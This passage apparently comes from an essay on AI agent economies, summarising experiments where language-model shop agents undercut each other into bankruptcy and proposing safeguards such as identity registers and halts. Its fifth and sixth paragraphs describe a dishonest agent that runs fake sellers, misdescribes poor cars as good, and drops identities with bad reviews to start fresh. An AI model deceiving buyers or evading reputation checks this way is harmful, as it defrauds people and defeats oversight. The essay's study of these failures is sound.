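*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) is the closest thing to a test. In its simulation, five language-model agents each ran a shop that sold the same product for 365 days. Each shop started with 500 in cash and paid 1 for every unit of stock and 2 a day in fixed costs. Customers compared the prices of three shops and bought from the cheapest.

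Each model ran the market three times, for a total of 15 shops per model. After undercutting one another below cost, 13 of the 15 shops went bankrupt with Gemini 3 Flash and 10 with GPT 5.4. None went bankrupt with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the Gemini markets, the surviving shop then charged about 3.4 times what the product cost. The product had a clear cost to anchor its price, but no competitors were left to push the price back down.

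The researchers then told some shops to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did, an instruction similar to a market maker's duty. When each customer saw only one shop, giving three of the five shops this instruction was enough to keep bankruptcies to two or three in 15. When customers compared three shops, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT shops still went bankrupt with three shops under the instruction. When customers compared all five, over 65% of shops went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had this instruction.

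Karten and colleagues conclude that showing customers more prices makes undercutting worse, but the set-up may explain part of this. When customers can see all five shops, the cheapest one gets every sale. A shop that sells nothing uses up its 500 within 250 days, so four of the five could fail without anyone selling at a loss. Some of the bankruptcies may therefore result from ordinary competition rather than a crash.

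The second experiment shows why identifiers might matter. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers, and one dishonest agent secretly controlled some of the sellers and described poor cars as good ones. When the share of favourable reviews for one of its identities fell below 0.3, it dropped that identity and opened a new one with a starting score of 0.8. With nine false sellers out of twelve, the dishonest agent took 10–17% of the revenue. Buyers avoided most of the bad cars, but they bid less often, about 6 times a round compared with 10 when three sellers were false.

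When six sellers were fake, telling buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating cut the fraudster's share of revenue by roughly 30%. The experiment did not test identifiers tied to a legal owner, which would directly counter the use of fake identities because a bad record would follow the fraudster to every new one.

The researchers also trained a small model to trade stably and honestly, and it outperformed all the larger models they tested. Developers can evidently train for these qualities. But the training rewarded much the same behaviour that the final score measured, and the model trained against copies of one untrained model, so it might do worse among unfamiliar agents.

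None of these experiments tested a circuit breaker, an agent channel or a register of owners. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges many of its measures are not yet fully developed in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, identity schemes for agents were at an early stage in November 2025, and it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

*Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised pilots, such as letting agents manage a university campus's energy, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water. A campus could run its agents with an automatic halt for some weeks and without one for others, and staff could take over the heating if something went wrong. This would show how often real problems triggered the halt and how often harmless events, such as a cold morning, did. The results would be less applicable to the open internet, where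 nobody can require every agent to register.
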